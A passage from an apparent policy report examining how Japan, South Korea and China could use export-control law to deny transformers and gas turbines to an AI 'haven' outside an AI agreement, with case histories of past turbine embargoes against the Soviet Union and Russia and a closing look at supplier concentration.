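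Japan tightened the conventional-weapons part of its export controls on October 9, 2025. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) explains that Japanese machine tools and electronic components had been found in weapons production after Russia invaded Ukraine. Exporters of certain high-risk goods must now check the buyer and the intended use themselves, and apply for a license if they find a weapons risk. METI names machine tools, integrated circuits, aircraft and their parts, navigation equipment and inspection equipment, none of which supplies power or cooling.

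METI also gained the power to demand a license for unlisted goods going to 27 trusted countries, including Germany and South Korea. The main reason, according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange* (2025), is to prevent buyers from routing goods through those countries. A haven might well try this through a dealer in Belgium, but METI can use the power only when it sees a risk of weapons use.

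The ministry's list of suspicious foreign organizations has the same limit, since a company that trained commercial models in a haven would not belong on it. The list names 835 groups in 15 countries and regions, according to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025).

### Japan's treaty clause

Article 48(3) of the same act is much more useful. It lets METI require approval for any kind of goods, or for all goods going to a particular place, as far as necessary for one of five purposes:

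- keeping Japan's international payments in balance;
- the sound development of trade and the national economy;
- performing Japan's obligations under a treaty or other international agreement;
- contributing to international efforts for world peace;
- carrying out a Cabinet decision under Article 10, which requires a particular need to protect Japan's own peace and security.

If a binding AI agreement required its members to deny transformers to havens, an export ban would fit the third purpose exactly, and METI would not have to claim that the data center had anything to do with weapons. A political declaration probably would not count as an "international agreement" under the act, so METI would have to justify the ban as a contribution to peace.

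The purpose the government cites for a restriction can matter in court. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully refused to let companies send certain goods to a trade exhibition in China. The government was following the rules of COCOM, the Western export-control group of the Cold War, but the act then allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. The companies got no damages, and Japan later added security grounds to the act. If METI relied on the peace clause and no other country had joined the ban, a turbine manufacturer could still make a similar argument, that Japan acting alone is not an international effort.

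If Japan acted alone, it would use Article 10. The government would have to bring the measures before the Diet, Japan's parliament, within 20 days and end them if the Diet disapproved. Japan has long banned all exports to North Korea, and the Cabinet extended the ban for another two years in April 2025.

#### What Japan refuses to sell to Russia

Japan used the peace clause for its bans on industrial goods. In June 2022 it listed 146 customs codes in METI's *外国為替及び外国貿易法に基づく輸出貿易管理令等の改正について* (2022), a notice on amendments to the export order. The codes covered several kinds of generator and some high-voltage switchgear. The only transformers covered were dry ones, which use no liquid insulation, so the large liquid-filled units in a data center's substation were still legal to sell.

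Japan later closed that gap. The list in METI's *外国為替及び外国貿易法に基づく輸出貿易管理令等の改正について* (2025), which added 335 codes, covers nearly everything a data center needs:

| Equipment | Customs code | On the January 2025 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 8504.23 | Yes |
| Medium-voltage transformers | 8504.22 | Yes |
| High-voltage switchgear | 8535 | Yes |
| Large diesel generators | 8502.13 | Yes |
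| Steam turbines | 8406 | Yes |
| Chillers | 8418.69 | Yes |
| Network switches | 8517.62 | Yes |
| Gas turbines above 5 MW | 8411.82 | No |

Japan's Russia list includes turbojets and turboprops but omits the codes for industrial gas turbines, the product for which Japan matters most. Some of these turbines may fall under another part of the Russia rules, and Japan separately bans nearly all exports to 561 Russian organizations with military links. Under existing law, the Cabinet could add one of the missing codes, 8411.82, to a list for a haven by the same procedure.

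That procedure is quick. The Cabinet approved the first industrial ban in principle on June 7, 2022, and it took effect ten days later. The January 2025 additions took 13 days. When the need is urgent, Article 51 also lets METI suspend shipments of chosen goods, or shipments to chosen destinations, for up to a month. METI could then hold a finished turbine at the port while officials drafted the order.

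#### Two exceptions a haven would like

METI normally refuses applications to export these goods to Russia, but it may approve those that fall under one of nine exceptions. A list for a haven would also need the exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid, but two of the others would cause trouble.

One exemption in Japan's export controls on Russia covers buyers wholly owned by companies from Japan or from partner countries, including the United States and EU members. It helps Western firms that still have factories in Russia. If Japan applied the same exemption to an AI haven, an American developer could buy Japanese equipment for a data center it had moved there to escape the agreement.

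The second exception covers exports that Japan particularly needs for its energy security. Japan imports almost all its natural gas, so a haven with large gas fields could offer a long-term supply contract and ask for turbines in return. METI would be wise to leave out the first exception and define the second narrowly.

#### Repairs and foreign factories

Japan can also restrict repairs of ordinary equipment, which the United States cannot do under ECRA. Article 25(6) lets the government require permission for services that Japanese residents provide to foreigners, if leaving them unrestricted would interfere with a treaty or with Japan's contribution to peace. In January 2025, Japan used its powers over services to restrict some business and design software for Russia. An order against a haven could cover a contract to inspect a gas turbine, and Article 48(3) could stop exports of the spare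 parts.

Article 25(6) also applies when a company in Japan sells goods that move directly between two foreign countries, so a Japanese manufacturer could not avoid a ban by having its Tokyo office sell a turbine stored in Singapore. But a foreign subsidiary that makes and sells its own equipment is not a Japanese resident. For example, although Hitachi of Tokyo owns Hitachi Energy, the subsidiary's Swedish transformer plant would still be subject to Swedish and EU law.

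### South Korea's situational license

South Korea is a large exporter of transformers, and Doosan Enerbility makes large gas turbines there. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires licenses for "strategic items", which again come mostly from the international lists. An exporter of other goods needs a "situational license" if the goods could easily serve to make or use weapons and the exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that the buyer intends this.

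For Russia and Belarus, the industry ministry replaced that suspicion with a list. Asia Economy's *Russia Tightens Export Controls... Military-Use Possible Items Must Obtain Permission* reports that companies need the ministry's approval to export the listed goods. The list grew from 57 items in 2022 to 1,402, according to Hwawoo, a Korean law firm. The last 243 came into force on September 9, 2024.

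It is unclear whether the 1,402 items include transformers, turbines and generators. The Korea Times (2024) lists metal-cutting equipment, parts for optical instruments, and sensors among the additions. KED Global reported that an earlier round added rechargeable batteries, heavy equipment and cars with engines of two liters or more. None of these is power equipment, but they are a small part of the list, so an exporter would have to look up each customs code.

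The examples show how loosely the ministry interprets the risk of military use. If that risk covers a family car, which is not an obvious missile component, it could also cover a 250 MW transformer. But Russia was fighting a war, and almost anything that strengthened its economy could help its army. The ministry would have a much weaker basis for presuming the same risk from a peaceful haven with a commercial data center.

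Article 5 of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act offers a better route, which does not depend on weapons. It lets the ministry restrict or ban exports as a special measure, for example to carry out duties under treaties and accepted international law to maintain peace and security, or to protect human life, health and safety. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Sanctions 2025*, name a public notice on special trade measures as one of the two main instruments of Korean export control, alongside the notice on strategic items. The ministry could easily use the first ground if South Korea ratified an AI treaty whose stated purpose was to keep the peace. Without such a treaty, it could argue that the haven's models endangered lives, although no Korean precedent comes close to that argument.

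The act is less certain to cover repairs than Japanese law is. It treats some services, including engineering, as exports, but a manufacturer could dispute whether ordinary maintenance is one of them.

#### Why South Korea joined the controls on Russia

South Korea had a strong commercial reason to adopt controls on its first 57 items. In February 2022 the United States extended its jurisdiction over many foreign-made goods going to Russia, but exempted countries that adopted similar controls of their own. South Korea was not exempt at first, so its companies faced having to apply to Washington for licenses. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on the Republic of Korea’s Partnership on Export Controls* records that BIS then exempted South Korea too.

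The same method could work for transformers. BIS could write a foreign direct product rule for the haven, based on American test instruments, and offer to waive it for any country that passed its own ban. The Korean government would have a reason to act even if it doubted the oscilloscope theory, because its manufacturers would rather deal with officials in their own country. A Korean ban would also be far easier to enforce, since Korean customs officers can stop a transformer at the port without knowing which instruments tested it.

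This bargain depends on a credible threat. Washington was already applying the rule to Russia, but if it only suggested that it might one day claim jurisdiction over transformers, Seoul could reasonably wait.

### China's export-control law

China's Export Control Law took effect on December 1, 2020. It covers goods, technology and services connected with national security and interests or with China's international obligations. That is broad enough to cover a transformer if the government wants it to be, and officials have several ways to proceed:

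- **A permanent listing.** The Commerce Ministry can add the item to its dual-use list.
- **A temporary control.** Under Article 9, the government can require licenses for an unlisted item for up to two years. In 2023 it did this to some civilian drones.
- **A ban on a destination.** Article 10 allows it to prohibit exports of controlled items to a particular country, organization or person.
- **The catch-all.** Under Article 12, an exporter of anything unlisted needs a license if it knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that the export may endanger China's national security and interests, or may serve weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

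The words "national security and interests" make this catch-all far wider than the Japanese or Korean one. Beijing could say that a haven's data center threatened Chinese interests without connecting it to a weapon. A court would be unlikely to overrule that claim, because a company refused a license can ask only for an administrative review, whose result is final. Article 12 also covers services, so Beijing could use it to stop Chinese engineers from maintaining a haven's turbines.

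China's State Council regulations on dual-use items, in force since December 1, 2024, require foreign buyers to commit to a stated use. Buyers may not change that use or pass the goods on without permission. Article 49 lets the Commerce Ministry extend the rules to specified goods made abroad with Chinese dual-use content or technology and sent to particular countries or organizations. This resembles the American rules on foreign-made goods, but the ministry must first decide which goods and destinations to cover.

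China can use these powers quickly. On December 3, 2024, it announced that it would in principle no longer allow exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the ban took effect the same day. It also warned companies in other countries not to pass the Chinese metals on. But the metals were already on its control list. Before it could restrict transformers, China would have to list them or impose a temporary control.

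#### The rules of October 2025

On October 9, 2025, China's Commerce Ministry went further with a rule on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and engines. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export certain rare-earth products made outside China if listed Chinese materials made up 0.1% or more of their value, compared with the usual American de minimis limit of 25%. The rule also covered some foreign products made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

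Under the notice, the ministry would examine applications case by case if the materials were for developing AI with potential military uses or for making advanced chips. That is closer to an AI end-use rule for an industrial material than anything in Japanese or Korean law.

Most of the rule's extraterritorial parts were due to start on December 1, 2025, but on November 7 China suspended the October measures until November 10, 2026. Under the same truce, the United States suspended its affiliates rule. It has since extended that suspension, which suggests that China has done the same, but either government could bring its rule back at short notice.

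The suspended rule would not have covered a finished transformer or gas turbine. China's leverage over turbines comes from a different measure. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for yttrium, a rare earth used in the coatings that protect turbine blades from heat.

#### If China joins the agreement

If China belonged to an AI agreement, it could stop exports of its transformers to the haven with a temporary control that applied only there, and later replace that control with a permanent listing. China's largest manufacturers of power equipment include state-owned companies, which would probably obey an informal instruction before the government published any notice.

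China could also help enforce the agreement against other suppliers. If a foreign turbine company kept selling to the haven, China's Commerce Ministry could refuse it yttrium, or grant each license only if the company promised not to supply havens. A company with a large stockpile could ignore this pressure for some time, but neither Japan nor South Korea could easily apply the same kind.

The other members would have to rely heavily on trust. China can lift a control as quickly as it imposes one. After reaching a trade deal, it suspended its metals ban and its rare-earth rules within weeks of each other. An agreement would need to require members to publish their licensing decisions, or at least share them with each other, so that the others could see whether a "temporary" control had quietly lapsed.

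#### If China stays outside

The same laws would then protect the haven's supply. China makes more transformers than any other country, and its export-control law would not require it to stop selling them just because other governments had signed an agreement.

Beijing could also forbid its companies to obey foreign restrictions. Under rules it issued in January 2021, the Commerce Ministry can order Chinese companies not to comply with a foreign law that improperly stops them from doing normal business with a third country. An American rule against selling Chinese transformers to a haven would fit these rules almost exactly. A Chinese manufacturer that tests its transformers with an American oscilloscope would face punishment in China if it obeyed BIS and might be listed by BIS if it didn't.

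China could also retaliate. Article 48 of its Export Control Law allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China's security and interests. If turbine suppliers refused to serve a haven friendly to China, China might take much longer to approve their yttrium licenses.

### What the three laws share and lack

The table assumes that each government wants to act.

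| | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ground with a binding AI treaty | Performing a treaty obligation | Treaty duties to maintain peace and security | International obligations |
| Best ground without one | International peace efforts, or a Cabinet decision | Human life, health and safety | National security and interests |
| Closest precedent | Industrial goods for Russia | Situational licenses for Russia and Belarus | Metals for the United States |
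| Power equipment in the precedent | Most kinds, but not industrial gas turbines | Unclear | None |
| Repairs by its own engineers | Can restrict | Uncertain | Can restrict |
| Goods made abroad | Only if a resident of Japan makes the sale | No broad power | Specified goods with Chinese content or technology |

The governments of Japan, South Korea and China can each restrict exports to a named destination by executive order, without a new statute. None of them has a rule for data centers that break an AI agreement. The catch-all controls in Japan and South Korea would be the wrong place to add one, because their purpose is to keep goods out of weapons. A separate order listing a few customs codes would be simpler and more likely to survive a lawsuit from a manufacturer.

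Resale is harder to deal with. Like the EU, Japan and South Korea have no general counterpart to American reexport rules. Japan has instead blacklisted middlemen who supply Russia. By September 2025, METI had banned exports of most Russia-listed goods to 56 organizations in other countries, including 31 in China, ten in Turkey and one in India. This works fairly well for electronics, which a smuggling network has to keep buying. But a haven needs only a handful of large transformers, so the dealer who supplies them may not mind being blacklisted after the sale.

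## What happened when turbines and power equipment were denied before?

Governments and manufacturers have tried several times to keep turbines from a particular buyer. These attempts usually caused delay and extra cost, after which the buyer got the original turbines or worse ones. The cases here all involve the Soviet Union or Russia, which had their own turbine factories.

### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1981 to 1982

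In 1981 the Soviet Union was planning a 4,650-kilometer pipeline to carry Siberian gas toward Western Europe. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the pipeline would have 41 compressor stations, nearly all driven by 25 MW gas turbines. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), three companies had contracts for 120 of these turbines: Nuovo Pignone of Italy for 57, AEG-Kanis of West Germany for 42 and John Brown of Britain for 21. All three relied on General Electric in the United States for the rotors, the spinning cores of the turbines.

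President Reagan cut off the rotors on December 30, 1981, in response to martial law in Poland. He used the foreign-policy section of the 1979 export act, ECRA's predecessor. But some rotors had already reached Europe, and a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a license from General Electric to make more. In June 1982, Reagan tried to close these gaps by extending the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under license, even if they had signed their Soviet contracts before the embargo (Perlow 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*). The controls on licensed technology resemble today's foreign direct product rules.

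The CIA thought most of the companies would have obeyed if their own governments had not intervened. John Brown, for example, used only General Electric components in its turbines, so it risked bankruptcy whether it broke its Soviet contract or lost its American supplier.

Three European governments backed the deliveries. Britain announced on August 2 that it would order firms to deliver. On August 23, France requisitioned the services of Dresser-France, a Texas company's subsidiary that was building compressors for the pipeline. West Germany said it had no power to give such an order but would welcome the deliveries.

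On August 26, French police guarded the loading of three Dresser compressors onto a Soviet ship. Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser-France off from all American exports, and a hearing commissioner granted it that day, according to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984). Similar orders followed against Nuovo Pignone and AEG-Kanis, which had each shipped two turbines, and John Brown, which had shipped six.

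Within two weeks, the United States limited these penalties to oil and gas equipment, partly because officials feared that a total ban would ruin John Brown and embarrass Prime Minister Thatcher, a close ally. Perlow cites the commerce secretary's estimate that even the narrower orders would cost four European firms between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years, and American companies about $600 million.

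#### The Sensor judgment

The rules also covered equipment for finding oil and gas. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, held back an order of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, because they were going to the Soviet Union. The buyer sued, and on September 17, 1982, the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver.

The court asked whether international law let the United States regulate a sale by Sensor, a Dutch company. It found that American ownership did not make Sensor American for this purpose (Voetelink, 2022, *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*). It also rejected the argument that the United States was protecting itself. Appleton explains that the court would have accepted that argument only if American national security or creditworthiness had been at stake, but these were foreign-policy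 controls.

American courts never decided whether the United States had jurisdiction. A federal court in Washington refused to suspend the order against Dresser-France without ruling on that question, and the case became moot when the sanctions ended.

The Dutch judgment came from a single district court and does not bind courts in Germany or South Korea. Still, a haven's utility could make the same argument against a European manufacturer that canceled a turbine order only because BIS had told it to. The manufacturer would have a better defense if its own government had also banned the sale. The United States would also be wise to describe its rule as a national security measure, though a court might not believe it.

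#### What the embargo achieved

Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, 1982, after ten and a half months. He announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans to limit credit to the Soviet Union and to buy no more Soviet gas while they studied other sources. Three hours later France said it was not a party to any such agreement.

The Soviet Union received all 120 turbines between 1983 and 1985, according to the CIA's *USSR* (1988). In August 1982 the agency had predicted the sanctions would delay the pipeline by about a year. The sanctions ended three months later, so the actual delay may have been shorter.

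The effect of denying equipment to the Siberia-Europe gas pipeline is hard to measure because the project had other problems. *Siberia-Europe gas line nears completion*, a 1983 article in the trade journal *Pipeline News*, described most of the work as well ahead of schedule. But Time's *East-West* reported in early 1984 that a fire had damaged the largest compressor station and that, according to an official in Washington, workers had built only one or two of the 41 stations. Moscow said Siberian gas had started reaching France on January 1. Western specialists suspected that it was coming through older pipes, which had spare capacity.

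The embargo had a larger effect on Soviet industry. The CIA's *USSR* (1984) estimates that a crash program raised yearly production of large pipeline turbines from about 1,000 MW in 1981 to 2,100 MW in 1983. The Soviets did this partly by diverting factory capacity from other industries. Even suppliers to the nuclear power program, which was already behind schedule, had to make parts for pipeline turbines.

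Many of the new turbines were unreliable. One 16 MW model ran for an average of 620 hours before an unplanned shutdown and was out of service 45% of the time. A 25 MW model averaged 526 hours, although its designers had expected about 3,000. Comparable Western turbines ran for thousands of hours. These figures come from the Soviet gas industry's own journals, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the failures. The export pipeline was largely unaffected because imported turbines supplied more than 80% of its power, so the failures mainly threatened the Soviet Union's domestic gas supply.

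Perlow also describes an earlier embargo, in which the Kennedy administration persuaded West Germany to cancel sales of wide steel pipe to the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador later thanked an American official for forcing his country to build its own pipe mills. But 20 years later the Soviet Union still could not mass-produce the widest pipe at the quality it needed, so a country that is denied a product can start making it and still not make it well.

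### Four turbines for Crimea

The European Union banned exports of energy technology to Crimea in December 2014, after Russia annexed it, but still allowed sales of power equipment to Russia itself. Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned company, bought four large gas turbines for a power station it said it would build at Taman, on the Russian mainland close to Crimea. It bought them from a St. Petersburg company that was 65% owned by Siemens.

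A year before Technopromexport received the turbines, The Moscow Times (2015) had already repeated a Russian newspaper's report that they were meant for Crimea. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, called the Taman station "non-existent" and valued the four turbines at €167 million.

Siemens relied on promises about where its turbines would be used. The contract barred Technopromexport from using them in a power station that supplied Crimea directly. According to Fox Business' *Germany's Siemens says Russia sent turbines to Crimea*, the customer also confirmed several times in writing that they would not go to Crimea. KHPG pointed out that if Technopromexport went bankrupt, whoever bought the turbines from it might refuse to honor the restriction.

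The turbines arrived in the summer of 2016. In July 2017 Siemens announced that someone had modified all four and moved them to Crimea illegally. According to Hromadske, a Ukrainian news outlet, Technopromexport said it had "modernized" them with Russian know-how and claimed that Siemens had refused to buy them back.

Siemens sued in Moscow and pursued criminal charges against people at Technopromexport, while prosecutors in Munich considered their own investigation. The EU added three Russian companies and three people to its sanctions list, according to Akin Gump's *Russia Sanctions*. Those listed included two Technopromexport companies and a deputy energy minister. None of this brought the turbines back, and by March 2019 two new power stations in Crimea were running on them.

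A haven could easily copy this method. European customs officers could not stop the finished turbines, because the factory was in Russia. A contract clause might have worked better if Siemens had kept the turbines in its own warehouse until its engineers saw foundations at Taman.

### Arctic LNG 2

Arctic LNG 2 is a plant in northern Russia that liquefies natural gas for shipping. Of these cases, it is the most like a haven's data center, because it is a single remote site that needs several hundred megawatts of its own power.

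Novatek, the owner of Arctic LNG 2, planned three production lines, each able to make 6.6 million tonnes of LNG a year. Natural Gas World's *Novatek eyes Turkish power solution for Arctic LNG-2 following Baker Hughes' exit* reports that the American company Baker Hughes was to supply about 20 turbines of up to 75 MW each. After the invasion of Ukraine, the EU's fifth sanctions package banned deliveries of gas liquefaction equipment, according to The Moscow Times (2022). Baker Hughes reportedly stopped its shipments and recalled its engineers in June 2022.

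Baker Hughes had delivered only four turbines to Arctic LNG 2, according to High North News' *China To Supply Key Turbines to Novatek's Arctic LNG 2*. The project's first line alone needed seven, according to ArcticToday's *American engineers exit Russia, leaving Arctic LNG projects in doubt*.

Novatek first tried to hire a floating power plant of 300 to 400 MW from a Turkish company, but the two could not agree on terms. It then turned to Harbin Guanghan, a Chinese turbine manufacturer, and redesigned the second line to run on electric motors. The turbines are based on Ukrainian designs from the 1980s, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant saw a serious risk that they would prove unreliable in the Arctic over the long term.

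The Chinese supply also seemed at risk for a time. Wison New Energies, the Chinese firm assembling the power plant, announced in June 2024 that it was ending all its Russian projects, according to Gas Processing News' *China's Wison New Energies to quit Russian projects* (2024). But gCaptain, a shipping news site, traced a large substation and the first of four power units from Wison's yard to Russia. The complete plant will have 24 turbines and produce about 650 MW.

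That is about one and a half times the computing load at Stargate Abilene in March 2026. China also supplied the substation, so Novatek did not need a Western company for either. A haven with a willing Chinese supplier could presumably buy much the same equipment, and would not have to fit the turbines into a half-built gas plant designed for different ones.

Even so, more than two years passed between Baker Hughes' departure and the first deliveries of Chinese replacement turbines, and two of the four power units had to wait for another Arctic shipping season. In about 2024, High North News' *Russia's Novatek to Complete Arctic LNG 2 by 2026 Despite Sanctions* reported that the missing turbines were still forcing redesigns and that work on one power module had stopped.

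Each year's delay to the second line reduced the plant's potential output by 6.6 million tonnes of gas, but Novatek could not sell even what the first line produced. That line started in December 2023, but American sanctions discouraged buyers and Novatek lacked icebreaking ships. The first cargo did not reach a buyer, in China, until August 2025. *Russia* (2024), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives the transport problem as one reason for a reported plan to drop the third line, which would cut the plant's capacity from 19.8 to 13.2 million tonnes. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Western sanctions on icebreakers stall Russia's Arctic LNG expansion* also describes the restrictions on ships as particularly effective.

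Novatek may therefore have lost very few sales in the first two years because of the missing turbines. A data center doesn't have this weakness, because it delivers its product over cables.

### Keeping foreign turbines running

Russia had more than 100 foreign gas turbines in its power stations when it invaded Ukraine, according to an article by Gustafson in bne IntelliNews. They provide about 9% of the country's generating capacity, but the Russian manufacturer Power Machines says foreign equipment makes up over 70% of the capacity in Russia's gas turbine and combined-cycle plants, which include the country's most efficient plants.

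General Electric stopped servicing its turbines in Russia on June 19, 2023 and shut Russian operators out of its remote monitoring system, according to Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023*. According to the same article, the power company Unipro coped by having Russian factories copy the spare parts it used to import. Unipro said this had prepared it well for a full inspection of one unit in 2024 and two more in 2025.

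Russia also had a repair company that already had experience with these turbines. www1.ru's *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades* (2026) reports that STGT, a Russian joint venture, was servicing 34 large gas turbines, up from 31 in 2021. The company carried out nine major inspections in 2025 and has its own method of restoring the parts that get hottest. This is an upbeat account from a Russian news site, but if it is roughly right, Russian engineers have learned to do much of the work that manufacturers hoped to keep to themselves.

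Russia has had less success with new turbines, which it began a program to build in 2018. According to www1.ru's *Russia's First F-Class Turbine Encounters Problems* (2026), the power company T Plus expects it will probably have to shut down and perhaps modify the first GTE-65.1 early in its operation. T Plus has asked for lighter penalties if the project is late. www1.ru's *Without UEC turbines, Russia is forced to pay China* (2026) quotes a manager as saying that another Russian design is not yet in serial production and that buying from China makes modernization much more expensive.

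None of this shows how often power stations have failed for lack of Western parts. bne IntelliNews cites a forecast that Russia could be 1.6 GW short of power by 2030, but that figure also reflects growing demand. The turbines could be wearing out faster in ways that don't show yet. After the 1981 embargo, the CIA found no evidence that a lack of spare parts had hampered Soviet pipelines, but thought postponed maintenance might shorten the turbines' lives.

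A haven would have no company of its own like Unipro or STGT, but it might be able to hire one, since STGT already works in Belarus as well as Russia. It could also buy several years' worth of spare parts along with the turbines, as the Soviet Union did. To prevent this, supplier countries would have to limit orders of spare parts before any dispute began.

### What the controls did to Russia's imports

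Individual projects may be unusual, so studies of trade as a whole are also useful. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) combined sanctions records with Russian customs data, company accounts, railway shipments and government contracts. The banned goods had made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports before the war.

The study compares how imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed over the same period (a "difference-in-differences" method), which helps separate the effect of the sanctions from the general effect of the war. Imports of a sanctioned product from a country that had banned its export fell by 55%. Russia made up for part of this by buying elsewhere and routing goods through third countries, but total imports of sanctioned products still fell by 27% through 2023. Russian firms that had depended on those imports produced 14% less.

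Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, counted the products that Russia could replace instead of measuring its average loss. They found that countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the supply of a third of the sanctioned products and two-thirds of the "strategic" ones. Russia had more success with the strategic goods, even though its opponents most wanted to stop those, perhaps because it tried harder to get them. If so, controls would be less likely to keep turbines from a haven, which would want them more than any other import.

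Prices also rose. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) used other countries' export records and found that Russia was paying more for sanctioned goods, often drastically more, even when they came from countries with no sanctions. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports research on 14 countries that found the average price of controlled goods rose by 75% between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of other goods stayed about the same. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13% fewer, so the price of each one roughly doubled.

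A similar premium would not stop a rich haven. Adding 75% to the price of the four Crimea turbines would come to about €125 million, while the chips for a 400 MW data center cost billions. These averages are also weak evidence about equipment that only a few companies make, and a buyer who needs a large turbine this year may not find a seller at any price.

### Would a haven do better or worse than Russia?

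Denial, delay and added cost are separate effects, and the four cases differ in how much of each they involved.

| Case | What the buyer never got | Delay | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pipeline | None of the 120 turbines | Up to about a year | A rushed program that produced unreliable turbines |
| Crimea | Permission to use the turbines there | About a year from delivery to the move | Modifying and moving the turbines |
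| Arctic LNG 2 | About 16 of 20 American turbines | More than two years for the replacements | A redesign and less proven turbines |
| Russian power stations | Western service after mid-2023 | Unclear | Copied parts and expensive Chinese turbines |

A large country at war may be a poor model for a small haven. Russia could order its factories to copy parts and its companies to accept losses, and the Soviet Union could turn old aircraft engines into pipeline turbines. A haven with no heavy industry could do none of this. Russia at least got bad turbines, but a haven would probably get no large ones if every foreign supplier refused it.

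But Russia had to maintain more than 100 foreign turbines and find substitutes for thousands of other products, so even leaky controls did real damage. A haven with one campus like Abilene would need only about ten turbines, and Crimea and Arctic LNG 2 suggest that one dishonest dealer or one Chinese contract could supply them all. The 27% fall in Russia's imports is an average over a great many purchases, so it is a bad guide to a haven's chances.

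These cases may also make denial look weaker than it is, because journalists write about turbines that reach Crimea but seldom hear about buyers who were refused and gave up. Most of these buyers also had the backing of a government or a large foreign supplier. European governments ordered the pipeline deliveries, and China supplied Arctic LNG 2.

Delay would also hurt a haven more than it hurt the Soviet Union. The pipeline's customers had signed up for 25 years of gas, so losing one year mattered fairly little. AI chips become outdated much sooner than that. A haven that bought its chips and then waited two years for turbines could lose a large part of their useful life, and its developers might leave.

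## Why would supplier countries find it hard to act together?

Supplier countries would find it hard to act together because a haven needs so little equipment. A 1 GW data center that made all its own power would use about 2% of the gas turbines the world can build in a year, and an even smaller share of the large transformers. To block it, almost every supplier would have to refuse to sell, and any that didn't would gain a rich customer. This is most likely to work for turbines, because three companies hold two-thirds of the manufacturing capacity and buyers already wait years. It is much less likely to work for transformers, because China makes more than half of them.

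### Who makes the equipment

BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 26 turbine manufacturers with 44 assembly plants. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan have about 66% of the capacity. BloombergNEF expects manufacturers to add 35 GW of annual capacity by 2030, for a total of 102 GW, which implies about 67 GW today. The same three companies have taken about 90% of orders since 2015 for the heavy-duty turbines that large power stations use, according to Argus Media.

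Companies from the United States and its allies also hold much of the remaining third. Solar Turbines and Baker Hughes are American, Doosan Enerbility is South Korean and Ansaldo Energia is Italian. China is the country most likely to hold out. Its manufacturers have little experience of exporting complete turbines, partly because they relied on foreign technology from joint ventures that often restricted exports (Jiang, 2026, *Global gas turbine capacity shifts toward China as demand surges*). But in November 2025 Dongfang Electric exported a 50 MW turbine to Kazakhstan, and North American data-center companies now ask Shanghai Electric about prices and delivery times. Chinese turbines still lag behind the best foreign ones in efficiency and operating hours.

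China makes about 60% of the world's transformers, according to *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026), or "more than half", according to an industry estimate in Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026). Its transformer exports rose 36% in 2025 to 64.6 billion yuan ($8.9 billion). The average price was 205,000 yuan, which implies roughly 315,000 transformers. Most of them must have been small, because a large power transformer costs millions of dollars. China's share of the market for large transformers may be quite different.

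The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* likewise finds that American factories met only 20% of demand for them in 2025. Estimates differ for the smaller distribution transformers. Both organizations say imports supply about half, while the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* puts the share at 25% to 30%. Mexico is the largest foreign supplier of transformers, with 34% of US imports by value, and it sells about 95% of its transformer exports to the United States.

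### How long buyers already wait

The big turbine manufacturers have sold most of what they can build for years ahead. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports backlogs of 116 GW at GE Vernova, 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW of large turbines at Mitsubishi, a total of 220 GW. The three can build about 44 GW a year (66% of 67 GW), so their backlog is five years of work at today's capacity, or about four if they expand as BloombergNEF expects. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) expects world capacity to grow more slowly, by about 30% by 2030 instead of more than 50%.

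Manufacturers quote similar delivery times. A Mitsubishi executive told S&P Global that new turbines take five years or more and that the company was signing contracts for delivery in 2031 to 2034 (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Siemens Energy's lead times are three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The company sees few signs of a slowdown, and its executives think demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

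Transformers arrive sooner, though most power transformers still take more than 12 months and the largest more than 24, according to Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*. US buyers wait longer, two to three years according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). The shortage may be easing, because buyers are turning to countries with surplus factory capacity. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* names Turkey, China, South Korea and India.

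### How much of the supply would have to refuse

Suppose the world's factories can make an amount *S* of some product each year, and the countries that refuse to supply the haven make a share *c* of it. The haven needs an amount *D*. Other customers of the remaining factories will not give up an amount *B*, whatever the haven offers them. The haven goes without only if

(1 − *c*) × *S* < *D* + *B*

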